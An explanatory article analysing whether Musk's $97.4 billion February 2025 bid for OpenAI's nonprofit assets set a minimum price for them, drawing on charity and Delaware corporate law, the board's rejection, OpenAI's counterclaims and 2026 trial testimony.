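# Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's nonprofit as a minimum price for its assets

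## What OpenAI's nonprofit owned and what the Musk group offered

On 10 February 2025 Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion in cash for the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the charity that controls the company behind ChatGPT. Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI was planning a restructuring in which the charity would give up much of its power over the company in return for shares, but OpenAI had not published how many.

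A charity may not transfer its property to private parties for too little. Musk's lawyer and several legal scholars therefore argued that OpenAI's charity should receive at least what the Musk group had offered, or that anyone proposing less should have to explain why. OpenAI's board rejected the offer, and OpenAI later called it a sham in court. The restructuring went ahead in a changed form in October 2025. How much the offer can prove about price depends on what the charity owned and what the investors proposed to buy, and press reports at the time were imprecise about both.

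### A charity with a company underneath it

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation without shareholders. Its founding certificate declared its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes and barred any part of its income or assets from benefiting a private person. The wording appears in the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations sent to California's attorney general. Since 2020 OpenAI's stated purpose has been to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

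Donations did not cover the cost of the computing power this required. In March 2019 OpenAI therefore announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and everything above it would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times the sum invested, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated caps with each investor individually and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

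The nonprofit also moved some of its assets into the new company. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, the nonprofit received a capped stake in exchange, in addition to its claim on whatever remained after everyone had reached their caps. The lawyers said that stake was worth the fair market value of the assets, citing an independent valuation that the nonprofit's board had commissioned.

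By early 2025, then, the nonprofit had control of the for-profit and a claim on its profits, most distinctively the profits above the caps.

The nonprofit controlled the for-profit through its board. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even at the expense of their financial stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, had no contractual right to those technologies.

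It is less clear how far this power reached in practice. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, then agreed within days to bring him back after staff and Microsoft objected. The petitioners took this as evidence that the nonprofit could not really exercise its control. OpenAI's lawyers maintained that the board came out of it stronger, with new independent directors. A buyer of the nonprofit's assets would have had to judge how effective that control was, because legal authority over a company is worth less if the staff can defeat it by threatening to leave.

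The claim on profits is hard to price for a different reason, which is that any figure is mostly a guess about how likely OpenAI is to become one of the most profitable companies in history. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, and the *Petition for Attorney General Action* cites reports that its internal projections showed no profit before 2029. The petition, drawing on press and analysts' accounts of terms that were never fully public, puts Microsoft's share at 75 percent of profits until it recovered its investment and 49 percent after that, up to a cap of apparently $92 billion. The nonprofit would receive 2 percent in the meantime. If those figures are roughly right, the nonprofit's claim would pay very little for many years and perhaps forever, but an enormous amount if OpenAI became that profitable. Some of OpenAI's founders expected something like the second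 outcome, writing in 2019 that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe its investors and employees.

OpenAI's lawyers and *Not for Private Gain* also disagreed about whether control was one of the nonprofit's assets. The lawyers described the charitable assets (the property a charity holds for its public purpose) as "principally" the nonprofit's capped and residual equity stakes. *Not for Private Gain* argued that control was so central that no amount of money could advance the nonprofit's purpose as well as control did. The disagreement makes a large difference to the valuation because buyers normally pay more for the power to direct a company than for a share of its profits alone. This extra amount, the control premium, enters the calculation only if the nonprofit is giving up control.

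### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) published the restructuring plan that led to the argument about price. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests, and would issue ordinary shares. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the existing company for some of those shares, "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors", and would hire staff to run charitable programmes in areas such as health care, education and science.

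OpenAI's reason was that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and investors on that scale wanted conventional equity. In October 2024 it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and the petitioners cite a report that this investment would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years. By January 2025 it was in talks with the Japanese investment company SoftBank about raising up to another $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, according to Dawn's *Musk-led group makes $97.4bn bid for control of OpenAI* (2025), which drew on Reuters reporting.

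In the post, OpenAI wrote that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" but did not say who would control the PBC, which was the most important question for the nonprofit. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) noted that the company had stopped short of announcing a transfer of control. Most readers still understood the plan as a transfer of control, including Delaware's attorney general, whose office later said the initial proposal would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit. It was also unclear whether the caps would remain. OpenAI did not comment on them, but *Not for Private Gain* pointed to reports that recent investors had made their money conditional on the caps' removal.

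On that reading, the nonprofit would lose its control and its claim on profits above the caps in exchange for an unspecified number of shares, so the fairness of the exchange depended on how many shares it received.

### Why the price was a legal matter

When a charity sells an asset for half its value, the other half passes from the public purpose to the buyer, which OpenAI's certificate forbids. A charity that parts with its assets must therefore get fair market value, the price a willing and informed buyer and seller would agree on when neither has to deal. This standard does not oblige the charity to sell, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems*, pointed out that a nonprofit board, unlike an ordinary company's, has no duty to take the best price on offer.

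The standard is especially hard to apply to restructurings like OpenAI's because there is no outside buyer to bargain with. The nonprofit's board controlled the company that would issue the shares, and Altman sat on that board while running the company. An independent valuation is meant to substitute for negotiation with a buyer.

OpenAI did not contest that the nonprofit should receive fair value for its assets. Its lawyers rejected the petitioners' charge that it had failed to protect charitable assets, and argued that the California cases behind the charge were different. One of them, *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), concerned a nonprofit that had allegedly transferred assets to its own members for nothing. The lawyers defended the 2019 transfer by saying that the nonprofit had received fair value, and the December plan again promised a fair valuation. The two sides disagreed about what counted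 as an asset and who should value it.

Enforcement falls to state attorneys general, since a charity has no shareholders who could sue over a bad bargain. OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes as "all of humanity". The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, partly to ensure that the nonprofit was treated fairly in financial terms.

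California has a role because OpenAI is based and mainly operates there. On 6 December 2024 the office of Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, wrote to OpenAI to ask how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth. The petitioners argued that California may protect charitable assets even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI's lawyers left open which state's law governed and cooperated with both offices.

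The usual precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. After it moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, it gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, The Markup reported. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the health-care conversions were a poor comparison because California has a statute specific to health facilities and because OpenAI had by then decided to leave the nonprofit in control. Robert Weissman, an advocate at the consumer group Public Citizen, had been pressing the comparison since before the December plan. In October 2024 he estimated that the premium for control of OpenAI was at least $30 billion, though his estimate was not based on a buyer's offer.

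### The letter of intent

Musk was meanwhile trying to stop the restructuring in court. He had sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in August 2024, accusing them of abandoning the charitable mission he had helped fund. In November he asked the judge to block the restructuring while the case went on. The judge heard arguments on 4 February 2025 and had not ruled when the Musk group made its offer six days later.

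It came as a four-page letter of intent to the nonprofit's directors from Marc Toberoff, the lawyer who represented Musk in the lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers filed it with the court on 12 February, so its terms are public. Toberoff (2025) wrote on behalf of xAI and six named investment firms:

- Baron Capital Group
- Valor Management
- Atreides Management
- Vy Fund III
- Emanuel Capital Management, the fund of the entertainment executive Ari Emanuel
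- Eight Partners VC, the venture firm that Joe Lonsdale runs as 8VC

He also mentioned unnamed "others" and did not say what each would contribute. xAI came first on the list, which was significant because the Wall Street Journal reported that xAI might merge with OpenAI after a deal.

The group proposed to buy "all assets" of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit. The buyers would have acquired its control of the for-profit, its rights to profits, and anything else it held directly. The nonprofit would have survived as a charity with a very large sum of cash. The models and the staff were mostly in the for-profit, where Microsoft, employees and other investors had their own claims, and the letter contained no offer for those claims. The proposal was therefore narrower than many headlines suggested. Law360's *Elon Musk-Led Group Makes $97.4B OpenAI Takeover Bid* (2025) described an offer for the artificial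 intelligence platform itself, and Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline*, wrote of OpenAI's "operating assets".

The $97.375 billion offer was for the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI, so it does not contradict the $157 billion at which investors had valued the whole business four months earlier. Toberoff made the importance of control explicit when he wrote that the price assumed OpenAI's public statements about the nonprofit's ownership and "complete control" of its for-profit entities were accurate.

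The financial terms look firm at first sight. The buyers expected to pay entirely in cash, and closing would not depend on their getting outside loans. They expected to close within 30 days of finishing their review of OpenAI. The letter would expire on 10 May 2025, or earlier if the nonprofit declined in writing.

Other clauses left the group considerable room to change the price or withdraw. The price was "approximately" $97.375 billion, which Toberoff based on a "limited review" of the financial information and projections available to the buyers. They wanted access to the nonprofit's books, records, facilities and personnel, and a full legal, financial and tax review that extended to the for-profit entities. The results had to satisfy the buyer "in its sole discretion". The final price would depend on negotiation, and neither side would have to complete the sale until both had signed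 a definitive agreement. Such terms are common in letters of intent, and a buyer without access to a company's accounts could hardly commit to more. Still, if the directors had accepted the proposal, they would have begun negotiations around that price without obliging the group to pay it.

Toberoff also issued a public statement the same day. He argued that if OpenAI's leaders were set on becoming a fully for-profit corporation, they had to compensate the charity fairly for losing "control over the most transformative technology of our time". He said the group was "prepared to consider matching or exceeding higher bids", which is weaker than a promise to match them. In January, he had urged the attorneys general to open the charity's assets to competitive bidding.

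Altman refused on X within hours, offering to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion instead, and on 14 February the board rejected the offer unanimously.

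## How the offer was said to set a minimum price

Musk's side asked for an auction a month before it made an offer. On 7 January 2025, Toberoff wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that they had to ensure OpenAI's charity received "at least fair market value". He assumed they would "provide a process for competitive bidding" to determine that value, and asked about the bidding's terms and timing, according to an Associated Press report in SHOOTonline. A Financial Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald reported that he thought only an auction could get the nonprofit the maximum value for its assets.

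OpenAI dismissed the letter as "lawfare", according to Business Standard's *Musk asks state AGs to auction OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring*, and kept its plan to have independent financial advisers set the value. No auction had begun by 10 February, when the Musk group bid $97.4 billion.

### From an offer to a minimum

The argument from that price to a minimum has four steps:

1. If the nonprofit gives up its assets, it must receive fair market value for them.
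2. Some of the people arranging the exchange have interests on both sides of it, so their own estimate of the value needs checking against outside evidence.
3. A cash offer from an outsider for the same assets is evidence of what they would fetch.
4. Anyone who proposes that the nonprofit accept less must therefore justify the lower figure.

OpenAI accepted the first step. The second draws on a Delaware rule about charities that deal with their own directors. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a family foundation had exchanged its shares in a company called Alleghany for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors held large blocks of Alleghany stock, and one was Alleghany's chairman. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors in that position must prove the "entire fairness" of the exchange, meaning that both the price and their dealings in reaching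 it were fair. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* reported that Delaware's attorney general listed the same test among the things she had to review in OpenAI's restructuring, in a brief she filed in Musk's lawsuit in late December 2024.

OpenAI's directors had fewer conflicts of interest than the foundation's, since most of them could not hold equity in the company. Their independence matters because the court in *Oberly* said that when independent directors approve an exchange, the burden of proof moves to the attorney general, although judges would examine the approval more closely than at an ordinary company. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, doubted that the directors were as independent as OpenAI suggested. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, recorded soon after the offer, she pointed out that OpenAI's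 definition covered only equity in OpenAI itself, so a director could have a stake in one of its business partners and still count as independent.

*Oberly* also supports the third step. The court said the "most economically meaningful way of judging fairness" was to compare the price with the one likely to be available in alternative transactions. If Alleghany had offered less than the foundation could probably have got in another transaction, the directors would have had to look elsewhere.

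But the foundation's directors won the case even though they had not looked for another buyer. Tax law required the foundation to sell, and the directors had good evidence that any other sale would have been at a discount. Delaware law therefore did not entitle OpenAI's nonprofit to the auction Toberoff had requested, so long as its board had reliable information about value. That information includes actual bids, and it is hard to see how a board could ignore one.

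### A price to match or a figure to explain

Some people who said the offer set a minimum price meant that the nonprofit had to receive at least $97.4 billion. Others meant that the board could accept less but had to explain why.

Press coverage leaned toward the view that the bid set a minimum price. *Musk Complicates OpenAI’s Plan* said the bid suggested that the nonprofit's assets alone were worth "at least $97.4 billion". Ghaffary and Metz (2025), in *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*, wrote more cautiously that Musk "may have just raised the floor" for what OpenAI needed to allocate. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen said that "If Musk's offer is legitimate, it sets a price" on what the for-profit must pay. He thought the nonprofit's board had failed its mission and that the proceeds should go to an independent charity instead.

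Most of the legal scholars held the weak version, even when they used the word "floor". Goldman (2025), in *Elon Musk’s OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty*, quoted Chan Loui as saying that the bid "sets a floor", but Chan Loui went on to describe a duty to explain why the nonprofit's interest was not worth that much or to show that OpenAI was offering something better. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told Bloomberg that the board was on "perfectly solid footing" in refusing, but that it could not ignore what the bid meant for valuing the nonprofit's assets.

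Stephen Diamond, a lawyer who had represented Musk's opponents in governance disputes at Tesla, took a similar view. He told TechCrunch, in *How Musk’s $97.4B bid could gum up OpenAI’s for-profit conversion*, that Musk was "exploiting" the board's obligation "to not undersell the asset", and that OpenAI had to pay attention to the bid.

Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, took neither side. She told Goldman that no person or for-profit company could own the nonprofit, but that a nonprofit can sell its assets, as many hospital charities have done. The decision belonged to the board, and a transaction this large would also involve the attorneys general and the courts, so Altman's refusal on X did not settle the matter legally.

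The weak version is much easier to defend, partly because a board would need only a credible valuation and a reasoned explanation of why the bid was higher. Providing these would still have been awkward for OpenAI, given the figures the press was reporting at the time.

### What matching the offer would have taken

OpenAI had not announced how large a stake the nonprofit would get. According to Obsolete, The Information reported in October 2024 that it would be at least 25 percent, then worth $37.5 billion. In late January 2025 the Financial Times put the likely figure at around $30 billion, with the final price still undecided. The Musk group offered more than three times that amount. Toberoff considered $30 billion a lowball, according to Del Grosso (2025) in *Musk’s Bid for OpenAI*.

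Because the nonprofit was to be paid in shares, the size of the stake that would match the offer depends on the value of the whole company. Three values were in circulation:

| Value of the company | Basis | Worth of a 25% stake | Stake worth $97.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $157 billion | Funding round completed in October 2024 | $39 billion | 62% |
| $260 billion | Funding talks reported in February 2025 | $65 billion | 37% |
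| $300 billion | The same talks, in other reports | $75 billion | 32% |

When the Musk group made its offer, only the $157 billion valuation came from a completed investment. The $260 billion and $300 billion valuations differ by the $40 billion that OpenAI hoped to raise from SoftBank, so they are probably for the same deal, before and after the new money. If so, the last two rows of the table describe the same block of shares, because a holder with 37 percent before the investment would have about 32 percent after it. OpenAI was giving its value as $300 billion by 23 April 2025, according to an Associated Press report on MarketBeat.

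At the October valuation, matching the offer would have made the nonprofit OpenAI's majority shareholder, although the company was restructuring partly to free itself from the nonprofit. Microsoft, the employees and all the other investors would have shared the remaining 38 percent. At a $300 billion valuation, the stake needed to match the offer was much closer to the reported 25 percent, and at about $390 billion, a 25 percent stake would have matched it.

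As the company's value rose, the strong version therefore became easier for OpenAI to satisfy, but $97.4 billion became a worse measure of what the nonprofit was giving up, because its control and its claim on profits presumably became more valuable too. Chan Loui thought the offer might be adequate if the company was worth $156 billion but was unsure that it was high enough at $260 billion. A minimum set in dollars in February could be out of date by the time anyone signed an exchange.

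The comparison also treats $97.4 billion in shares as equal to $97.4 billion in cash. Chan Loui stressed that the nonprofit would need money it could spend, and that shares it could not sell would be of little use. But shares would let the nonprofit benefit if OpenAI kept growing, while a cash sale would leave it with no stake in the company.

Control accounts for much of the difference between the offer and the reported stake. Obsolete put the usual control premium at 20 to 30 percent of a company's value and the upper end at 70 percent, which at a $300 billion valuation comes to between $60 billion and $210 billion. If a 25 percent stake at the October valuation of $157 billion, or $39 billion, was fair payment for the nonprofit's claim on profits, the remaining $58 billion of the offer was for control. That is 37 percent of the October valuation, somewhat above the usual range.

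This calculation is only illustrative, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the reported 25 percent already included a premium for control. The usual premiums may also not suit OpenAI, because buyers pay them to run a company for their own benefit, while the nonprofit had to use its control for its mission. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, doubted that anyone could price control of a company that might soon build AGI. He told Obsolete in October 2024 that such control could be worth "almost infinite amounts of money" and that he expected litigation.

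### Whether the offer measured the right thing

The Musk group wanted to buy everything the nonprofit owned, whereas OpenAI planned an exchange in which the nonprofit would survive and keep a stake in the company. Courts have refused to compare prices for different packages. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Mendel v. Carroll* (1994), the family that controlled Katy Industries offered the other shareholders $25.75 a share, and an outside firm then offered $27.80 for the whole company. According to LexPlug's summary, the court found the two offers fundamentally different because the outside firm was paying for control, which the family already had. The board had no duty to force through the higher bid.

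This helps OpenAI less than it first appears to. The Carroll family paid no control premium because it was not acquiring control from anyone. OpenAI's nonprofit, however, held control and was apparently about to give it up. A party that gives up control should receive the premium, so on that reading Musk's offer and OpenAI's plan were comparable in the most important respect. They are not comparable in that respect if the nonprofit keeps control, as OpenAI decided in May 2025 that it would.

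The charity would have survived under either proposal. Michael Wyland, a nonprofit governance expert whom Goldman interviewed, said the nonprofit would have had to spend any proceeds on its mission, and that Musk would not have controlled its board unless the sale documents provided for it. Chan Loui thought Musk's proposal might fit the charity's purpose better, because OpenAI's plan would have turned the nonprofit toward general charitable work.

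A second doubt is that xAI competed with OpenAI and could gain from owning it or slowing it down in ways that other buyers could not. One rival's special reasons for paying more might not count toward fair market value. *Oberly* gives this some support. Alleghany saved $26 million in tax by buying back its shares from the foundation, and Delaware's attorney general argued that a fair price would have included part of the saving. The court disagreed because fairness depended on what the shares were worth in the foundation's hands, not in Alleghany's.

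The best reply comes from the same passage of the judgment. The foundation had no claim to Alleghany's savings because it had no better alternative, and any price above its next best alternative was fair. If a rival really will pay $97.4 billion, that offer becomes the next best alternative, whatever the rival's reasons. This reply depends on the offer being real, so it fails if the rival wanted only to raise the price for somebody else.

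The Musk group had also not seen OpenAI's books. Bidders in that position may offer too little, to allow for problems they might find later. The price would then be a poor estimate of the assets' value but could still serve as a minimum, since the true value would be higher. The case for a minimum would be weaker if the group had offered too much and would have lowered its price after inspecting the books, as the letter of intent allowed. OpenAI's directors could have tested this by giving the group access, although few boards would open their books to a competitor that was also suing them.

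The last objection is that price was the wrong test. Ghaffary and Metz reported that Andrew Nussbaum, a lawyer for the board, said the directors' "sole fiduciary duty" was to the mission and that a competitor could not decide what served that mission. Encode, an advocacy group that supported Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, called control over AGI "priceless", much as *Not for Private Gain* later did.

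This seems a sufficient reason for refusing Musk, but it does not explain why the nonprofit should give OpenAI's investors the same control for less. To defend that, the board would have had to argue that the restructuring advanced the mission enough to make up for the lower price. Chan Loui sketched the likely argument, which is that OpenAI would benefit humanity by reaching AGI first, that it needed enormous investment to do so, and that investors would not provide it while the nonprofit was in charge. She was skeptical because OpenAI's stated purpose is that AGI should benefit humanity, not that OpenAI should build it first. A board that accepted the argument could have preferred the smaller sum in good faith, but it would have had to explain why, which is all that the weak version requires.

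### Whether the board had to seek the best price

The strong version would have a firmer legal basis if OpenAI's directors had been obliged to get the best price available. Delaware imposes such a duty on ordinary companies. According to the law firm Stradley Ronon, *Revlon*, a 1986 decision of the state's supreme court, requires a board that has decided to sell the company or a controlling stake to maximize its value for the stockholders. Even then, the directors need not take the highest bid. Faegre Baker Daniels' *The Corporate Guide* lists other factors they must weigh, including the financing, the risk that the deal will not close, possible illegality, and the bidder's identity and record.

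*Revlon* probably does not apply to a charity, because the duty exists for the benefit of stockholders and OpenAI, Inc. had none. Mead and Pollack observe that courts generally apply corporate law principles to nonprofits, but also that scholars and courts have long disagreed about what nonprofit directors owe. In *Oberly*, the court applied corporate law to a charity but said its directors had a "special duty" to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. Those two aims can conflict when the highest bidder would be bad for the mission. Del Grosso, like Nolan, concluded that a nonprofit board may turn such a bidder down.

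A later case makes it still less likely that *Revlon* would bind OpenAI's nonprofit. On 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to get stockholders the best price in a sale of control. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) explains that the law requires these directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, and that a duty to maximize price would conflict with that requirement. The decision does not cover charities. But if a stated public purpose is enough to exempt a company that has stockholders, the case for exempting a charity, which has none, is even stronger.

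OpenAI also said that it was not selling. Toberoff could answer that exchanging control for shares is a sale in substance. That answer has some force, because *Oberly* itself concerned an exchange of shares, and the court examined the price as it would have in a cash sale. But the case establishes only that the exchange had to be fair, not that the board must deal with the highest bidder.

Chan Loui thought the board still had to analyze unsolicited offers, even if it then refused them, because OpenAI had opened the market by announcing that it would compensate the nonprofit for its interest. Toberoff told The New York Times (*OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk’s $97.4 Billion Bid for Control of the Company*, 2025) that the directors had "strict fiduciary duties" to consider the bid carefully and in good faith. Part of the board's analysis was whether the bidders could and would pay. Chan Loui expected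 the attorneys general to weigh the offer by Musk's evidence for it, starting with where the money was coming from.

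## The board's rejection and the dispute in court over whether the offer was genuine

OpenAI's board took four days to reject the Musk group's bid. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, announced on 14 February 2025 that OpenAI was "not for sale" and that the directors had unanimously rejected "Mr. Musk's latest attempt to disrupt his competition." In the passages Ghaffary and Metz quoted, Taylor gave no opinion on the price but said that any reorganization would strengthen the nonprofit and its mission.

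The directors may well have had a view on the price. According to the counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed against Musk in April, they met to discuss the letter of intent, commissioned legal and financial analyses of its terms and asked senior employees for briefings. They also discussed what to do if Musk escalated his attempts to gain control. This is roughly the treatment Rose Chan Loui had thought a board owed an unsolicited offer, although OpenAI said in the same filing that it had recognized the offer as a feint. OpenAI did not disclose the financial analysis's conclusions in the filing.

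### Musk's offer to withdraw

The offer became part of Musk's lawsuit before the board voted on it. His request for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the restructuring until a trial, was still pending. OpenAI told the court that the offer undermined his central claim that the charity's assets could not be "transferred away" for "private gain", because he was now proposing to transfer them to himself and his co-investors.

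Musk's lawyers replied in a filing on 12 February that he would withdraw the bid if the board agreed to "take the 'for sale' sign off its assets by halting its conversion" (Botros, 2025, *Elon Musk says he’ll withdraw his $97 billion bid*). Two days earlier, Toberoff had said that if OpenAI's leaders insisted on a for-profit company, they had to compensate the charity fairly.

Someone can consistently believe that a charity should keep its property and that, if it will not, it should at least get full price. A sale at full value is also not obviously a transfer for private gain, since the charity receives as much as it gives up. OpenAI's objection is stronger against Musk as the buyer, because he had accused OpenAI of turning a charity's technology to commercial use and then proposed that a group led by his own AI company own it.

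The conditional withdrawal is harder to interpret as evidence about price. In one sense Musk conceded nothing, because any offer lapses if the owner decides to keep the property. But he was offering to give up the purchase in return for the same result he was seeking from the judge, which suggests he valued stopping the restructuring at least as much as owning the assets. It also raises the question of whether the other investors wanted the assets, as they supposedly did when they offered tens of billions of dollars, since Musk's lawyers were prepared to trade their offer for a concession in his lawsuit.

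Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction on 4 March 2025, writing that Musk had not shown he was likely to win. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion* that she also thought the offer undermined his "claim of irreparable harm". A court grants this kind of order to prevent harm that money could not repair later. Musk had just offered a sum for everything the nonprofit owned, which made it difficult to argue that money could not compensate for the loss of those assets.

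The offer had therefore weakened Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring, regardless of its effect on the price. Gonzalez Rogers did not rule that the restructuring was lawful. She offered a trial as early as that autumn because of the public interest and the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred."

### OpenAI's counterclaims

On 9 April 2025 OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI. It accused them of unfair competition under California law and of interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. Both claims relied on the allegation that the offer was a sham, meant to disrupt OpenAI while it was raising money and discussing its restructuring with the attorneys general. OpenAI supported this with several factual allegations that vary a good deal in strength.

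The most serious problem is that the letter contained no evidence that the group had the money. Buyers often provide proof of funds only after a first letter, but few offer nearly $100 billion in cash in that letter. According to OpenAI, xAI announced a valuation of $80 billion in late March, so the company leading the group was worth less than the price it had proposed. Musk, the richest man in the world, could perhaps have made up much of the difference, but the letter did not commit him to do so or state how much any buyer would contribute.

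One investor, Ron Baron, did give a figure. His firm, Baron Capital, was among the six named in the letter. According to OpenAI, when Baron discussed the offer on CNBC, he admitted that he had done very little work on it and had committed only $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. He first described this as his personal money, although the letter named his firm. If the other named firms had committed similar amounts, Musk and the unnamed investors would have had to provide almost all the money.

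According to OpenAI, Baron also suggested that the purpose of the bid was to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents, and the letter of intent similarly asked for access to OpenAI's records, staff and premises. A group that mainly wanted to see a competitor's records would have had a reason to name a large figure whether or not it intended to pay. Baron's remark is probably the most damaging one about the offer by a bidder, though it was an investor's loose answer on television and OpenAI's lawyers chose which words to quote.

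OpenAI's complaint that none of the investors had examined the business is weaker, because they needed the access they were asking for to do so. OpenAI added that the letter referred to its financial "projections", although OpenAI had never published any or given them to the group. But newspapers had reported on OpenAI's internal projections, and the group might have used those reports. Doing so would make the price poorly informed, but would not in itself make it dishonest.

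OpenAI also alleged that the price was a joke, a reference to 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's novel *Look to Windward*. Banks's science fiction series has supplied names for several SpaceX rockets. The actual bid was $97.375 billion, which matches the character's name only after rounding. As evidence, OpenAI cited a newspaper commentary and Musk's known liking for the books. This proves little on its own, but nobody from the bidding group had publicly explained how it arrived at such an exact number.

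OpenAI also pointed out that the investors were close associates of Musk, some with large stakes in his companies. They could have joined as a favor, but investors often back the same person repeatedly, and these could equally have joined because they trusted him with their money, as they had before.

OpenAI's description of its injuries is the part of its counterclaims most directly relevant to the minimum price. Besides the cost of advisers and staff time, it complained of a "very public effort to artificially" raise the floor for the nonprofit's valuation, borrowing the last part of the phrase from a CNN article. It argued that Musk had taken no part in OpenAI's own valuation process and had "purported to put a price" on the nonprofit's assets.

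This complaint is in some tension with the rest of OpenAI's case, because an offer that everyone recognized as a stunt would not have changed what anyone thought the assets were worth. OpenAI answered that the offer had caused confusion, which is possible, since investors and regulators cannot immediately know whether a bidder is serious. Still, by objecting that this price was artificial, OpenAI in effect conceded that a credible outside price would affect what the nonprofit received.

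Musk asked the court to dismiss the counterclaims or postpone them, and Gonzalez Rogers refused on 12 August 2025. According to Sophia, in *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*, the judge concluded that the allegations were legally sufficient to proceed, meaning that they would amount to a valid claim if the facts were true. She did not decide whether the group had the money or intended to buy, although headlines about the "sham bid" made the decision sound like a finding against Musk. OpenAI still had to prove its case. The Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported that the same order permanently dismissed three claims from Musk's own lawsuit, including two for racketeering.

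### Jared Birchall's testimony

The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk had dropped his fraud claims days earlier, leaving the jury with two of his original 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Neither claim required the jury to decide whether the offer was genuine.

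Musk's lawyers had tried to keep the offer out of the trial, arguing that evidence about it, and about xAI's business generally, was irrelevant and would prejudice the jury. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers agreed only in part. She did not want a "mini-trial about xAI", but she considered Musk's credibility and financial incentives "directly at issue" and refused to exclude the testimony and exhibits he had objected to on those grounds. His reluctance is understandable even if the offer was sincere, because a jury that heard about it might have seen him as a competitor rather than a wronged donor.

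On 30 April, Musk's own lawyers raised the offer. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, was finishing some routine testimony when they passed a note to the colleague questioning him, who then asked about the bid. His answer, reported in The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman*, was the fullest account of the group's purpose that anyone on Musk's side gave in court. Birchall said that a lawyer had asked California's attorney general to make sure the nonprofit received proper value, and that Altman was negotiating "on both sides of the table". He said the group made its offer to account properly for what the nonprofit owned and to "create a market bid that would need to be considered by the attorney general."

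This closely follows the argument for a minimum price, including the worry about people with interests on both sides of the exchange. It also fits the timing, because Toberoff had asked the attorneys general for competitive bidding a month before the offer. Birchall did not mention wanting to own OpenAI's assets or having a plan for them.

OpenAI's lawyers objected, and Gonzalez Rogers sent the jury home early and questioned Birchall herself. Birchall said he had telephoned the investors to ask whether they wanted to join, then passed them on to lawyers, and that the total price was the only number he had discussed with them. He said the price had come to him from the legal team, not Musk, but he could not remember who had chosen it. He could not recall anyone except Toberoff producing an analysis behind it. He also did not remember discussing the offer with Musk at all.

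The judge told Birchall she was "still struggling" to see how he could have had conversations to raise such a sum and remember nothing about them. When he explained that Musk's circle had long relationships with the investors, she replied, "You must have been very convincing. You're not very convincing today."

His answers caused a further problem for Musk's lawyers. Before the trial, they had blocked OpenAI's questions about the offer by claiming that the relevant conversations were privileged, meaning legally protected as confidential exchanges between lawyers and clients. Birchall now told the judge that the offer was strictly a business deal and that no lawyer had told him it was part of the litigation. Conversations about a business deal do not normally have that protection. Toberoff eventually admitted that he had written the note, and said he had thought it appropriate. Atkins (2026),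 in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, reported that Musk's lawyers had also failed that day to object to a document during his cross-examination, which risked letting in evidence about the offer.

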